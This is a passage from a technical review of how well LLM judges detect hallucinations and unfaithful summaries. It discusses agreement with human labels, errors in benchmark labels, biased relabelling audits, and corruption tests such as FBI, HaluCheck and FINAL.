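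FaithJudge needs human labels for every article, so it suits a leaderboard that gives each new generator the same articles to summarise, but it doesn't help someone check a summary of a new document. It also gave mixed verdicts on the borderline cases, flagging 38 of the 67 questionable summaries and 34 of the 84 benign ones.

### Small trained verifiers as a comparison

A tester who only needs to know whether a document supports a claim can also use a small model trained for that purpose. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a family of such verifiers. The largest version in the paper has 770 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of leading language models. Its training data come from larger models, and one of the two methods for making them works like this:

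1. GPT-3.5 splits a human-written claim into single facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when a reader combines them.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all of these sentences and therefore supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes a second document without one of the sentences, and a further check confirms that the fact no longer follows.

The verifier learned from pairs of similar documents, only one of which supports the whole claim. Its training data included about 14,000 of these examples and 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset. According to the paper, it matched GPT-4's accuracy at 1/400 of the cost, without first splitting sentences into separate claims.

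LLM-AggreFact combines eleven human-labelled datasets, up from ten at first. Each item has a document, a claim (usually a sentence by a language model) and a human label for whether the document supports the claim. The labels measure faithfulness to the document, even when the claim came from a closed-book answer and the document was found afterwards. *Verify with Caution* (2025) reports that GPT-4-Turbo and a seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck model led the public leaderboard when it was released.

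The gap between large and small models looks modest. On Tamber and colleagues' four datasets, the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck averaged 73.5% balanced accuracy on whole summaries, compared with 77.4% for GPT-4o with its best prompt. MiniCheck also beat several prompted judges of similar or greater size. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) compares the same MiniCheck model with 12 language models on claims from 14 benchmarks. The largest models did best when their prompts included worked examples, but label errors and ambiguous items affected the ranking.

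Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report results on LLM-AggreFact for a checker made by their employer, Genstrata. The checker combines three models and accepts a contradiction only if two of them find it. It averaged 79.5% on all 29,320 test claims, level with the best system on the leaderboard in mid-November 2026. The top five systems on the leaderboard were within a point of each other, and all are "decision models", which return probabilities for fixed answers instead of writing text.

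One of the three models was an unnamed general-purpose frontier model. Hobbs and Hinson also ran it alone, with one prompt per claim, on a sample of 2,992 claims. It scored 79.6% and the full checker scored 80.0% on the same claims, a difference well within the margin of error. A single prompt to a strong model did about as well as anything published.

A balanced accuracy near 80% can still mean many false alarms. The other two models in the checker accepted about 89% of the supported claims and caught about 67% of the unsupported ones. If one claim in ten were unsupported, 100 claims would produce about 7 correct flags and 10 false ones. The frontier model caught more unsupported claims but also rejected more supported ones, so its balanced accuracy was nearly the same.

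### Questions from medicine, law and other professions

The checker's results varied much more between datasets than between systems. It scored 90.6% on one dataset and 60.0% on *ExpertQA*, for which Malaviya and colleagues (2023) collected questions from experts to study answers in specialised fields. They mention medicine and law as areas where false information does particular harm.

All the leading systems score between 59.0% and 60.6% on ExpertQA, although their results elsewhere differ more. Because the systems have different designs, the similar scores may be partly due to the labels or the documents. Specialist claims may also be hard for all of them in the same way. In either case, a judge that scores 80% or 90% on general text may not agree equally well with specialists. The leaderboard gives a single figure for all of ExpertQA's fields, so it doesn't show how judges do on medicine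 or law alone.

### Newer judges

Several recent papers use an LLM judge to label their data and report a short validation against human judgments. The most favourable result is in *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), where GPT-5 mini judged the factual correctness of 1,853 human-labelled answers from the TruthfulQA dataset. It flagged 869 of the 873 false answers and 83 of the 980 true ones. Raw agreement was 95.3%, and the counts give a kappa of about 0.91. Most of the false alarms were true answers that hedged or left something out.

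GPT-5 mini missed 16% of the hallucinations in the test by Valjakka and colleagues but less than 1% here, probably in part because their test used longer answers and counted a single wrong detail as a hallucination. TruthfulQA's own answers are also public and several years old, so GPT-5 mini may have seen them in training. The 95.3% figure was measured on these answers because labelling the output of the study's own generators by hand would have taken too much work, so it doesn't show how well the judge did on that output.

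Two other validations used texts from the study itself. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two annotators labelled 150 examples with the same instructions as the judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. The judge's kappa was 0.80 with one annotator and 0.86 with the other, and the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.79. Because the judge was also one of the generators under test, the researchers checked whether it was more accurate about another model's output than its own, and found similar agreement for both.

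*Listen to the Layers* (2026) validates Gemini-2.5-Pro on questions and summaries with labels from two graduate students who specialise in hallucination. It reports a ratio:

relative agreement = kappa between judge and people / kappa between people

The ratio of the judge's kappa to the two students' kappa averaged 0.84. The ratio adjusts for tasks that are hard for everyone, but it doesn't show how high the agreement was. A ratio of 0.84 could mean that the judge's kappa was 0.67 and the students' was 0.80, or that the judge's was 0.42 and the students' was 0.50.

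How a question is framed can also make perfect agreement easy. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026), Gemini-2.5-Flash matched human labels on all 200 examples of one test, where it only had to say whether a model had refused to answer or hallucinated. It had no option to label an answer correct, so it didn't have to check any facts. On two tests with finer categories, it agreed with people on 83% and 86% of examples, with kappas of 0.75 and 0.74.

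### What explains the spread

The table collects the main results. Figures in different units can't be ranked against each other, and several studies report no human baseline for the same texts.

| Study | What people labelled | Target | Judge | Agreement with labels | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | News summaries | Faithfulness | ChatGPT, step-by-step prompt | Balanced accuracy 61–83% | Not reported |
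| Li and colleagues | ChatGPT's responses to general requests | False, unverifiable or irrelevant content | ChatGPT | Accuracy 79% | Fleiss' kappa 0.81 |
| Kulkarni and colleagues (Begin only) | Chat replies | Faithfulness | GPT-4o-mini | Weighted F1 0.71–0.84 | Not reported |
| Janiak and colleagues | Short answers, many of them disputed | Correct answer to the question | GPT-4o-mini | Kappa 0.72 | Kappa 0.80 |
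| Bao and colleagues | Summaries that divide detectors | Faithfulness | GPT-4-Turbo | Balanced accuracy 58% | Alpha 0.58–0.75 |
| Tamber and colleagues | The same kind, without borderline cases | Faithfulness | o3-mini with labelled examples | Balanced accuracy 84% | Not reported |
| Hobbs and Hinson | Claims paired with documents | Faithfulness | Unnamed frontier model | Balanced accuracy 80% | Not reported |
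| Valjakka and colleagues | Answers from small generators | Factual correctness | GPT-5-mini | Kappa 0.63–0.77 | Kappa 0.81 |
| *Max-pooling Network Revisited* | Answers supplied with TruthfulQA | Factual correctness | GPT-5 mini | Kappa about 0.91 | Not reported |
| *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations* | 150 outputs of several models | Hallucination under the study's own rules | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | Kappa 0.80 and 0.86 | Kappa 0.79 |

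Tamber and colleagues ran the same judges and prompts on four datasets, which makes it possible to separate some of the causes. GPT-4o with Luo and colleagues' prompt scored 85.1% on one set of summaries by language models, 81.6% on summaries of meetings, 80.4% on summaries by older systems and 62.5% on FaithBench. The choice of texts alone changed the score by more than 22 points.

The choice of judge mattered about as much. On the dataset where GPT-4o reached 85.1%, Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.7% with the same prompt, and two open models with about 70 billion parameters both scored 81.3%. Across three prompts, GPT-4o's score on that dataset ranged from 75.7% to 85.1%. The prompt that checked a list of claims scored lower than the two that judged the whole summary at once, so splitting a summary into claims did not help here.

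Disagreements about faithfulness are often about how much a reader may infer from the document. Accuracy in judging factual correctness depends more on the subject and on how many details an answer contains, which may be why GPT-5 mini did so well on TruthfulQA's ready-made answers but missed one in six hallucinations in longer answers.

A judge could match the kappa of about 0.80 between human annotators and still be less accurate than a typical annotator. Janiak and colleagues compared their judge with the consensus of three people, which is easier to agree with than one person because it corrects some individual mistakes.

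## How reliable are the human labels?

The agreement figures so far assume the human labels are correct. *Verify with Caution* states this assumption for LLM-AggreFact and leaves testing it to future work. Researchers who have re-checked similar labels have mostly found errors in 6% to 21% of them, enough to change how good a judge appears to be.

### Why people disagree

Annotators can label the same answer differently because they have no exact definition of a hallucination. In Mu-SHROOM, a competition at SemEval-2025, teams marked the hallucinated passages in language models' answers. The system entered by Voznyuk, Gritsai and Grabovoy (2025) also flagged misspelt names and titles, which the official annotators did not always count as hallucinations.

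Readers also differ in how much they will infer. *Verifying the Verifiers* sorts 159 ambiguous claims from fact-checking benchmarks by the main source of ambiguity. In 38% of them, the document was incomplete or only hinted at the fact, for example when the claim gave a person's full name and the document did not. Another 30% could be read in more than one way, 20% required outside knowledge, and 10% depended on rounding. One claim followed from its article only if the reader knew that "Red Devils" and "United" are the same football club. A model made that connection, but an annotator who doesn't follow football might not.

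Annotators also make plain mistakes when texts are long. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) describe training 18 annotators for the benchmark TRIVIA+. The annotators compared answers with source passages that averaged about 9,300 characters and ran to 94,000. After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time. Chen and colleagues suspect that the length of the passages caused the errors, and they collected up to six votes per sentence to make the final labels more accurate.

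Annotators can also miss most of the hallucinations in a text. In a set of 408 examples from RAGTruth, one of the datasets in LLM-AggreFact, annotators originally marked 86 hallucinated passages. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that a later re-annotation marked 865. Stricter rules or marking shorter passages may explain part of this tenfold increase, but probably not all of it.

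### What a perfect judge would score

Label errors limit the agreement that any judge can reach. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers contain a hallucination. A perfect judge flags exactly those 200, but an annotator misses 40 of them and wrongly flags 40 of the 800 correct answers.

| | Annotator flags the answer | Annotator does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge flags the answer | 160 | 40 |
| Perfect judge does not flag it | 40 | 760 |

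Raw agreement is 0.92, and the judge's measured precision and recall are both 0.80. Chance agreement is 0.68, so kappa is 0.75.

A second annotator who makes errors at the same rates, independently of the first, would agree with the first on 860 answers, for a kappa of only 0.56. The perfect judge therefore agrees with each person better than they agree with each other. Under these assumptions, there is a simple formula for the ceiling:

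highest possible kappa = √(kappa between annotators)

Valjakka and colleagues' two annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.81, which would put the ceiling at 0.90. GPT-5-mini reached 0.63 to 0.77 on their data, so label errors of this kind can't account for the whole gap. But if both annotators tend to make the same mistakes, for example because they trust the same wrong web page, their kappa is too high and the real ceiling is lower.

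The effect of label errors also depends on which labels are wrong. Chen and colleagues corrupted 15% of their test labels and remeasured the accuracy of a prompted judge, which had been 74.9% on the clean labels. When they flipped labels at random, accuracy fell to 66.4%, close to the 67.4% expected if the label errors were independent of the judge's errors (0.749 × 0.85 + 0.251 × 0.15). When they instead used the votes of real annotators who had disagreed with the final label, it fell only to 72.4% or 70.7%, depending on how they chose the votes. They suspect that human errors cluster on hard cases. The judge is often wrong on those too, and with only two possible labels, it is marked correct when it makes the same error as the annotator.

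Labels from a model can hide far more of a judge's errors than human labels can. Chen and colleagues also used the plain judge's own verdicts as labels, although about a quarter of them were wrong. A version of the judge with three examples added to its prompt scored 93.0% against those labels but 73.8% against the clean ones.

### Audits of benchmark labels

The share of wrong labels depends heavily on which examples the auditors check. In *TRUE*, Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) combined eleven datasets labelled for faithfulness and rechecked some of the labels, including ones that their three best metrics had disagreed with. Two of these metrics used entailment models and one used question answering, so none was a prompted judge. The label was wrong in 35 of 80 examples where all three metrics had disagreed with it, 27 of 100 where only one or two had, and 10 of 100 drawn at random.

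In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) re-checked 160 examples from each of four TRUE datasets. Four language models relabelled the examples, each with four prompts. Two of the researchers then judged every example where the models' combined verdict differed from the original label, without seeing either one. They found errors in 6% of the original labels for paraphrases, 8% for fact verification, 17% for summaries and 21% for Begin, the collection of chat replies that Kulkarni and colleagues also used. In one Begin example, the source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, yet the reply "She is the nominee in 2016" was labelled inconsistent.

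The researchers often disagreed at first, with a kappa of 0.49, which rose to 0.85 after they discussed their differences. Crowd workers with minimal qualifications did much worse, with a kappa of 0.07 on 400 examples.

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, four models checked 1,749 claims, and pairs of researchers inspected 344 on which a model had argued convincingly against the label. They found 117 wrong labels, 159 ambiguous cases and 68 errors by the models. After they corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous claims, the small verifier MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth in a ranking that excluded the four models used to pick out the claims. But the audit could only find wrong labels that at least one of those four models disputed, so any that only MiniCheck would have challenged remain in the data and count against it.

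Errors can also spread from one benchmark to the next. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that mistakes in source datasets, including mathematics and general knowledge datasets, reappeared unchanged in later benchmarks. TRUE and LLM-AggreFact are both built from older datasets, so they may have inherited errors in the same way.

### Two models against the benchmark labels

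In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had people settle cases where models disagreed with the labels on two sets of news summaries from TRUE, QAGS-C (235 summaries) and SummEval (1,600). GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each read the article and the summary, gave a reason for their judgment, and copied the first unsupported passage they found or wrote "none".

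When the two models and the benchmark label did not all agree, two of the researchers reviewed the summary. They could see the label and both models' reasons and passages, and they applied their own definitions of hallucination. They worked separately at first, agreeing on 88% of the QAGS-C cases and 83% of the SummEval cases, and then discussed the rest. If they still disagreed, a majority vote decided, with one vote each for the two researchers, the two models and the original label.

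They reviewed all 41 disputed QAGS-C summaries and overturned 22 labels. On SummEval, they reviewed the first 100 of 242 disputed summaries and overturned 78. Most of the changes (16 of 22 and 56 of 78) were from "consistent" to "hallucinated". In *Verifying the Verifiers*, more corrections went the other way, from unsupported to supported, so annotators don't err consistently in one direction.

Measured accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 86.0% to 90.2% for GPT-5 Mini and from 87.7% to 96.2% for Gemini. For SummEval, Atasoy and colleagues estimate a rise from 88.7% to 91.0% for GPT-5 Mini and from 86.9% to 90.7% for Gemini, assuming that the 142 unreviewed conflicts resemble the 100 reviewed ones. Under that assumption, however, their own counts give about 94% for GPT-5 Mini and 98% for Gemini, so it is best not to rely on the published SummEval estimates.

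### Is the judge better than the annotators?

Atasoy and colleagues suggest that models can catch subtle inconsistencies that annotators miss. Some of the 100 overturned labels must have been wrong, but the rise in accuracy is weak evidence that the models are better than the annotators, because a review of this kind would almost always raise accuracy.

Reviewing human labels only where a judge disagrees with them can raise the judge's measured agreement but cannot lower it, because nobody rechecks the items where the two already agree. Suppose a single judge and the human labels agree on 800 of 1,000 items. If reviewers look only at the 200 disagreements and change half of those labels to match the judge, measured agreement rises from 80% to 90%. Reviewers who tossed a coin for each disagreement would produce about the same rise.

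The original annotators would also score 90% against the corrected labels, since the review overturned 100 of their 1,000 labels. Most such studies don't include this comparison, but readers can calculate it from the number of overturned labels.

| Judge and data | Judge against original labels | Judge against corrected labels | Original labels against corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 80% | 90% | 90% |
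| GPT-5 Mini, QAGS-C | 86.0% | 90.2% | 90.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, QAGS-C | 87.7% | 96.2% | 90.6% |
| GPT-4, four TRUE datasets | 73% | 83% | 87% |

Only Gemini did better than the original labels. GPT-4 gained ten points in the audit by Nahum and colleagues, although the reviewers upheld the original label in just over half of the disagreements.

Even these corrected figures are probably too high, because they miss errors that the judge and the annotators share. If both are wrong on 40 of the 800 agreed items, the true accuracy of each is 86%, not 90%.

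Medical statisticians call this problem discrepant resolution. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises companies in its guidance on diagnostic tests not to report accuracy figures revised this way, because the revision assumes without evidence that when two results agree, both are correct. According to the guidance, reviewing disagreements can show which of two methods is right more often, but only if the reviewers' verdicts are reliable. The same condition applies to the review that judged SAFE correct in 76 of 100 disagreements with human annotators.

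The reviewers in Atasoy and colleagues' study may not have judged independently, because they saw the models' arguments. In an experiment with 410 annotators, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that people readily adopted labels suggested by a language model. When the researchers used those labels to test the model, its F1 score rose by as much as 0.56 for some categories. Those tasks were subjective, so the effect may be smaller when people can check a summary against an article. But Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that the models' reasons and passages can influence reviewers. Their tie-breaking vote also counted the verdicts of the models under test, and the FDA warns that a benchmark built partly from a test's own results will tend to favour that test.

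### The SemEval team that scored below its own systems

A comparison from Mu-SHROOM, made without reviewing disagreements, also seems to favour machines. The official labels covered passages that more than half of the annotators marked. A system's score was its overlap with those labels, meaning the number of characters that both marked divided by the number that either marked. If two people each mark 10 characters and 6 are the same, the overlap is 6/14, or 0.43.

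Members of the team from the University of California, Santa Cruz, also averaged that score when they labelled the English practice data themselves. In *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Huang, He and colleagues (2025) report that their best annotator scored 0.48 and their best system 0.57. They write that all their systems beat their best annotator, but their results include versions that scored between 0.22 and 0.46 on the same data.

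Huang and colleagues describe their approach as having "better-than-human accuracy", but they say their own scores could also be low because they did not have the same reference texts as the official annotators and may have followed different guidelines. The best system also had an advantage because software had tuned its prompt to match the official labels. This tuning explains only a little of the lead, since two versions without it still reached 0.55.

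The comparison is good evidence that a well-designed system can predict where a group of annotators will mark errors better than an outsider can. It is weaker evidence of who is right, because a team member who marked a real error that most official annotators had missed would have lost points for it.

### Fairer ways to check

A fairer review also includes items on which the judge and the labels agree, which the FDA considers necessary for an unbiased estimate. In the example with 1,000 items, reviewers could check all 200 disagreements and a random 100 of the 800 agreements. If 5 of those 100 are wrong, about 40 of the 800 probably are, and the estimated accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. Because the sample is only 100 items, the 95% range is still wide, at roughly 81% to 89%.

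The reviewers should not see the original label or the judge's verdict, and the disputed and undisputed items should be mixed so that reviewers can't guess which are disputed. They also need a written definition and the same evidence that the judge had. Scoring both the judge's verdicts and the original labels against the new labels would then show whether the judge or the annotators did better.

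The existing audits meet only some of these conditions. Nahum and colleagues hid the labels but reviewed only disagreements. Honovich and colleagues drew a random sample, but used it to estimate how common label errors are, not to correct the metrics' scores. For a new version of RAGTruth, *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* compared a model's verdicts with the old labels, and two researchers reviewed the 1,546 conflicts, about 58% of the data. They also checked 70 random cases without a conflict and found more than 98% correct, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of 4%, which would mean about 45 wrong labels among the cases that nobody reviewed.

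Checking some agreements doesn't remove the reviewers' own mistakes. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of methods for medical tests that lack a perfect standard, says it is still unclear whether adding a sample of agreements removes enough of the bias. It also lists formulas that correct a test's measured accuracy when the error rates of the imperfect standard are known. For hallucination labels, finding those rates would require carefully re-checking a random sample.

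Some labels will stay ambiguous however careful the reviewers are. For medical results that are neither positive nor negative, the FDA suggests calculating accuracy twice, counting them once as positive and once as negative. Researchers could treat ambiguous hallucination labels the same way. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, 159 of 1,749 claims were ambiguous, so switching how they are counted could change a judge's accuracy by up to nine percentage points.

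## Do the scores fall when errors are added?

In a corruption test, a researcher changes one or more facts in a correct text and compares the metric's scores for the two versions. If the score doesn't fall, the metric has missed the error. The researcher knows the error is there because they added it, whereas human labels can be wrong or ambiguous.

This kind of test predates prompted judges. In *GO FIGURE*, Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) inserted up to three errors into summaries and measured the Pearson correlation between the number of errors and a metric's average score. Pearson correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, from 1 if they rise together exactly, through 0 if they have no linear relationship, to −1 if one falls steadily as the other rises. A good metric should therefore come close to −1. ROUGE-L failed on one-sentence news summaries,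 where its score rose slightly as the researchers added errors such as negated verbs. FEQA, a question-answering metric, passed with −1.00. But on 250 summaries of the same kind, written by a language model and labelled by people, FEQA's correlation with the real errors was 0.04. Part of the difference arises because averaging hides how erratic the scores of individual summaries are.

In *BUMP*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) had people write 889 pairs of summaries that differ by a single error. BARTScore measures how probable a summary is under a language model, given the article. In the larger part of the set, it scored the corrupted version lower in 91.9% of pairs, the best result of 12 metrics, but its AUC was only 0.60, little better than guessing. Its scores apparently differ more between articles than between the two versions of one summary, so a corrupted summary of one article can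 score higher than a faithful summary of another. A metric's scores can therefore fall when errors are added and still be of little use with a fixed threshold.

### The FBI study of 2024

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan et al., 2024) applied the test to prompted judges. GPT-4-Turbo answered 500 requests and then altered its own answers, and students checked the alterations. The resulting set, FBI, has 2,400 altered answers. 516 contain only harmless changes, and the rest have faults in facts, reasoning, writing or following instructions. On average, the five judges missed the faults in more than half of cases.

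The results for the 483 answers with factual errors depended heavily on what the judge model, GPT-4-Turbo, was given. Without a reference answer, it failed to lower its score for 54% of them with a simple prompt, and for 74% with a prompt that asked it to assess hallucination. When it compared the original and altered answers side by side, it failed to prefer the original in at least 42% of cases. With the original as a reference answer, it gave full marks to only 11% of the altered answers.

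That last figure is partly due to a more lenient test. Any score below full marks counted as a success, so a judge that never gave full marks would have a perfect result. Llama-3-70B came close to this, giving full marks to 1% of the answers with factual faults and to only 13% of those with harmless changes. GPT-4-Turbo gave full marks to 63% of the answers with harmless changes, so it did distinguish between the two kinds. In 69 of the 483 answers, the "factual" fault was the omission of an important fact rather than a false statement.

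### Five versions of one answer

Gharsallah and colleagues tested whether scores fall step by step as errors accumulate. They posted their paper in September 2026, but the experiments date from 2025. They took 100 questions that people had typed into Google, with answers of 250 to 700 characters drawn mostly from Wikipedia, and made five versions of each answer:

1. A language model paraphrases the correct answer. This is version A0.
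2. A program marks phrases that carry facts, such as dates and quantities. It skips the subjects of sentences and any phrase that shares an important word with the question.
3. A language model ranks the phrases by importance, and the program keeps the top share, for example 80%.
4. The program divides these phrases into four groups, each with a mixture of more and less important facts.
5. A language model replaces one group at a time with plausible falsehoods. Each version from A1 to A4 keeps the earlier changes and adds new ones.

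One of the questions asks from whom the United States won its independence. The correct answer describes Independence Day, and the versions change it as follows:

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| A0 | None. Congress adopted the Declaration on July 4, 1776, and the colonies were no longer under British rule |
| A1 | The date becomes August 5, 1776 |
| A2 | The year becomes 1781 |
| A3 | The federal holiday becomes "an unofficial event", and the earlier vote for independence moves from July 2 to August 2 |
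| A4 | The new country becomes the "United States of the Colonies", and British rule becomes Spanish rule |

Gharsallah and colleagues scored all 500 answers in three ways. Single-prompt judges received the question, the answer and the reference answer, then wrote feedback and gave a score from 1 to 5. Ragas used GPT-4o-mini to compare the claims in each answer with those in the reference answer. In a cheaper variant of Ragas, an open model split the text into claims and an entailment model checked them.

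Besides Pearson correlation, the researchers used Kendall's tau, which considers only the order of the scores. Five versions make ten pairs, and without ties the formula is

tau = (pairs in which the more corrupted version scores higher − pairs in which it scores lower) / all pairs

If the score falls at every step, tau is −1. If only A2 and A3 are in the wrong order, it is (1 − 9) / 10 = −0.8.

| Method | Model | Pearson | Kendall |
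|---|---|---|---|
| Single-prompt judge | Gemma 3 4B | −0.63 | −0.79 |
| Single-prompt judge | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| Single-prompt judge | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | −0.71 | −0.76 |
| Single-prompt judge | Phi-4 14B | −0.74 | −0.81 |
| Single-prompt judge | Prometheus 2 7B | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| Single-prompt judge | Qwen2.5 7B | −0.63 | −0.72 |
| Ragas | GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Claims with an entailment model | Gemma 3 12B | −0.82 | −0.96 |
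| Claims with an entailment model | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.83 | −0.94 |

Kendall's tau is closer to −1 than Pearson correlation in every row. This is probably because tau compares versions of the same answer, while Pearson correlation is also weakened if a metric scores some questions higher than others across all versions, as BARTScore did.

### Do pipelines beat single prompts?

Gharsallah and colleagues conclude that pipelines detect factual errors significantly better than single-prompt judges. The choice of models weakens this comparison, because most of the judges were small open models and the study didn't test GPT-4o-mini, the model behind the Ragas result, as a single-prompt judge. However, Llama 3.3 70B was tested in both roles. It reached −0.74 as a judge and −0.83 when it only split the text for the entailment model, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. A better language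 model is therefore not the only reason for the pipelines' lead.

A bigger problem is that the test and the metric both count facts. Each version alters more facts than the one before, so a metric that counts correct facts will fall in nearly even steps. About 20% of the facts are unaltered in A4, and the average Ragas score fell from 1 to about 0.2. The test's design would lead one to expect this match, which the paper presents as a sign of good calibration.

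A perfect detector that gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to any answer containing a false claim would score the five versions 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The Pearson correlation between these scores and the level of corruption is −0.71, which is within the range of the single-prompt judges. The correlations therefore show that the judges' scores fell less evenly than the pipelines' scores, but not that the judges missed more errors.

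The number of altered facts is also a poor measure of how bad an answer is. In the Independence Day example, the answer to the question stays correct until A4, which replaces the British with the Spanish. In an example about the song "Jeanie with the Light Brown Hair", A1 already names the wrong songwriter. In a third, about who breaks a tie in the US Senate, all five versions correctly name the Vice President, and one change in A1 turns "a total of 264 times" into "approximately 264 times", which is hardly an error. A judge that weighed errors by their importance would give these three A1 answers very different scores, which would lower its correlation.

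Human judgments don't settle whether the levels are right. For 20 of the questions, an expert also wrote the five versions by hand. Two evaluators compared each machine version with the expert's, without knowing which was which. They could choose the one that better fitted the intended level, accept both or reject both. Leaving out A0, the evaluators agreed on 41 of 80 pairs (51%), when chance would produce 45%, and kappa was low, at 0.113. They preferred opposite versions in only two cases and often accepted both, so the machine's corruptions were probably about as good as the expert's. But the evaluators did not rank the five versions from best to worst, so it isn't clear that people would see the same even steps between levels.

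Other studies disagree on whether checking individual claims works better than judging the whole answer. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* reports that its claim-based method improved mainly in recall, and suggests that checking claims helps with partly hallucinated answers, which whole-answer judges often miss. On the summaries that Tamber and colleagues used, checking a list of claims did worse than judging the whole text. Pipelines do seem better for grading how much of a long answer is wrong, but their advantage is unproven for deciding whether an answer contains any error.

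### Pointing to the error

A judge can lower its score for the wrong reason, for example by objecting to a correct date and overlooking a false name. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) therefore required judges to list every error in a summary. Its benchmark, FINAL, has 1,405 news summaries with 2,131 errors, none of them deliberately inserted. Each error has a short description. One says that the summary places a woodland in Carmarthenshire when the article places it in Llennyrch. The labels measure faithfulness to the article.

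GPT-4o matched the judges' descriptions with those in the benchmark. Precision and recall are calculated over individual errors, not whole answers. The table shows the results for a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning. The last column shows results for a pipeline modelled on FActScore, in which the same model does every step.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 of the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
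| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

On average, the judges missed more than two in five errors, and more than a third of the errors they reported were not real. The single prompt did better than the pipeline overall, but most of the difference comes from Gemini. For the other three models, the averages are 0.61 and 0.59. This comparison is cleaner than the one with Ragas because each model was used in both designs, and it shows no clear advantage for either.

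Asking for a list of errors also improved the yes-or-no verdict. When the researchers counted a summary as unfaithful if the judge listed at least one error, the F1 score was higher than when they asked directly whether the summary was consistent. When asked directly, the judges wrongly flagged fewer faithful summaries but missed more unfaithful ones. A tester who only needs a label may therefore still do better to ask for a full list.

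GPT-4o came second to Claude in this test, even though it may have had a small advantage. The annotators used GPT-4o to find errors that the original dataset had missed, which raised the number of errors by 31%. The benchmark is therefore more likely to include errors that GPT-4o can recognise.

### Which errors are hardest?

The most common error missed by the judges in FINAL was a true detail that the article does not mention. Such details made up 102 of the 150 missed errors that Peisakhovsky and colleagues examined for GPT-4o. In one example, a summary correctly names an asteroid, Ryugu, but the article says only that a spacecraft landed on an asteroid. When annotators replaced true additions with false ones, such as one British city for another, GPT-4o caught 88.1% of the false ones. This is strong evidence that it was relying on its own knowledge, even though the task was to check the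 summary against the article. Its recall of 0.51 therefore understates how well it detects false statements.

The older metrics that Ma and colleagues tested had a different weakness. They were generally worse at detecting errors built from the article's own words than errors that introduced new words. They were also poor at detecting subtle changes that require common sense to recognize. When an annotator changed a building's "communal elevator shaft" to a "communal staircase", 9 of the 12 metrics gave the summary a lower score. When another annotator changed "communal" to "private", only 4 did, although the article says that several businesses use the elevator.

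Most false alarms in FINAL occurred when judges flagged facts that a reader could easily deduce from the article or details that the summary had left out. They flagged these omissions even though the prompt limited them to what the summary contained. Anyone using such a judge to correct summaries would therefore have to reject many of its suggestions.

Some errors have no exact location. In *MedHal-Loc*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) had language models mark the false passages in 40 hallucinated medical answers from an existing dataset. A human expert reviewed 18 of the marked passages and accepted only one, because the typical error reversed the whole conclusion instead of changing a single word. The researchers therefore inserted small, separate errors into 300 correct statements for their main test. One of the five detectors had the second-highest F1 for detecting hallucinations but located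 the inserted errors no better than chance. It split each text into facts about pairs of medical terms and often failed to extract the one containing the error.

### Do newer judges do better?

The best newer judges are much better at noticing inserted errors, but many are still weak. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, tested 14 models on the HaluCheck benchmark. Language models had inserted obvious, moderate or subtle errors into its English and Chinese texts, which were based on Wikipedia and question-answering datasets. The judges could answer "uncertain" for half a point, so always answering "uncertain" would score 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 84%, while most of the others scored between 50% and 70%. Almost all the models were substantially worse at locating and correcting the errors than at noticing them.

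The 84% can't be compared directly with the FBI results, because HaluCheck also counts whether the judge accepts correct texts. Still, the figure suggests considerable progress since 2024, when GPT-4-Turbo, judging without a reference answer, failed to lower its score for more than half of the factual errors. Letting the models reason at length or search the web improved results further, but neither solved the problem.

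HaluCheck also includes encyclopedia-style articles about nonexistent people and things. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 often answered "uncertain" on the English articles, while some smaller models flagged more of them as hallucinations. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the smaller models may simply be overconfident. A metric that counts only definite flags would rank them above the stronger models, although "uncertain" is a reasonable verdict on a name the judge has never seen and cannot look up.

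## What besides factual error changes the verdict?

A corruption test changes a fact and checks that the score falls. The opposite test leaves the facts alone and changes something else, such as the wording of the prompt or the length of the answer. A metric that measures factual error should give the same verdict after such a change.

### The wording of the prompt

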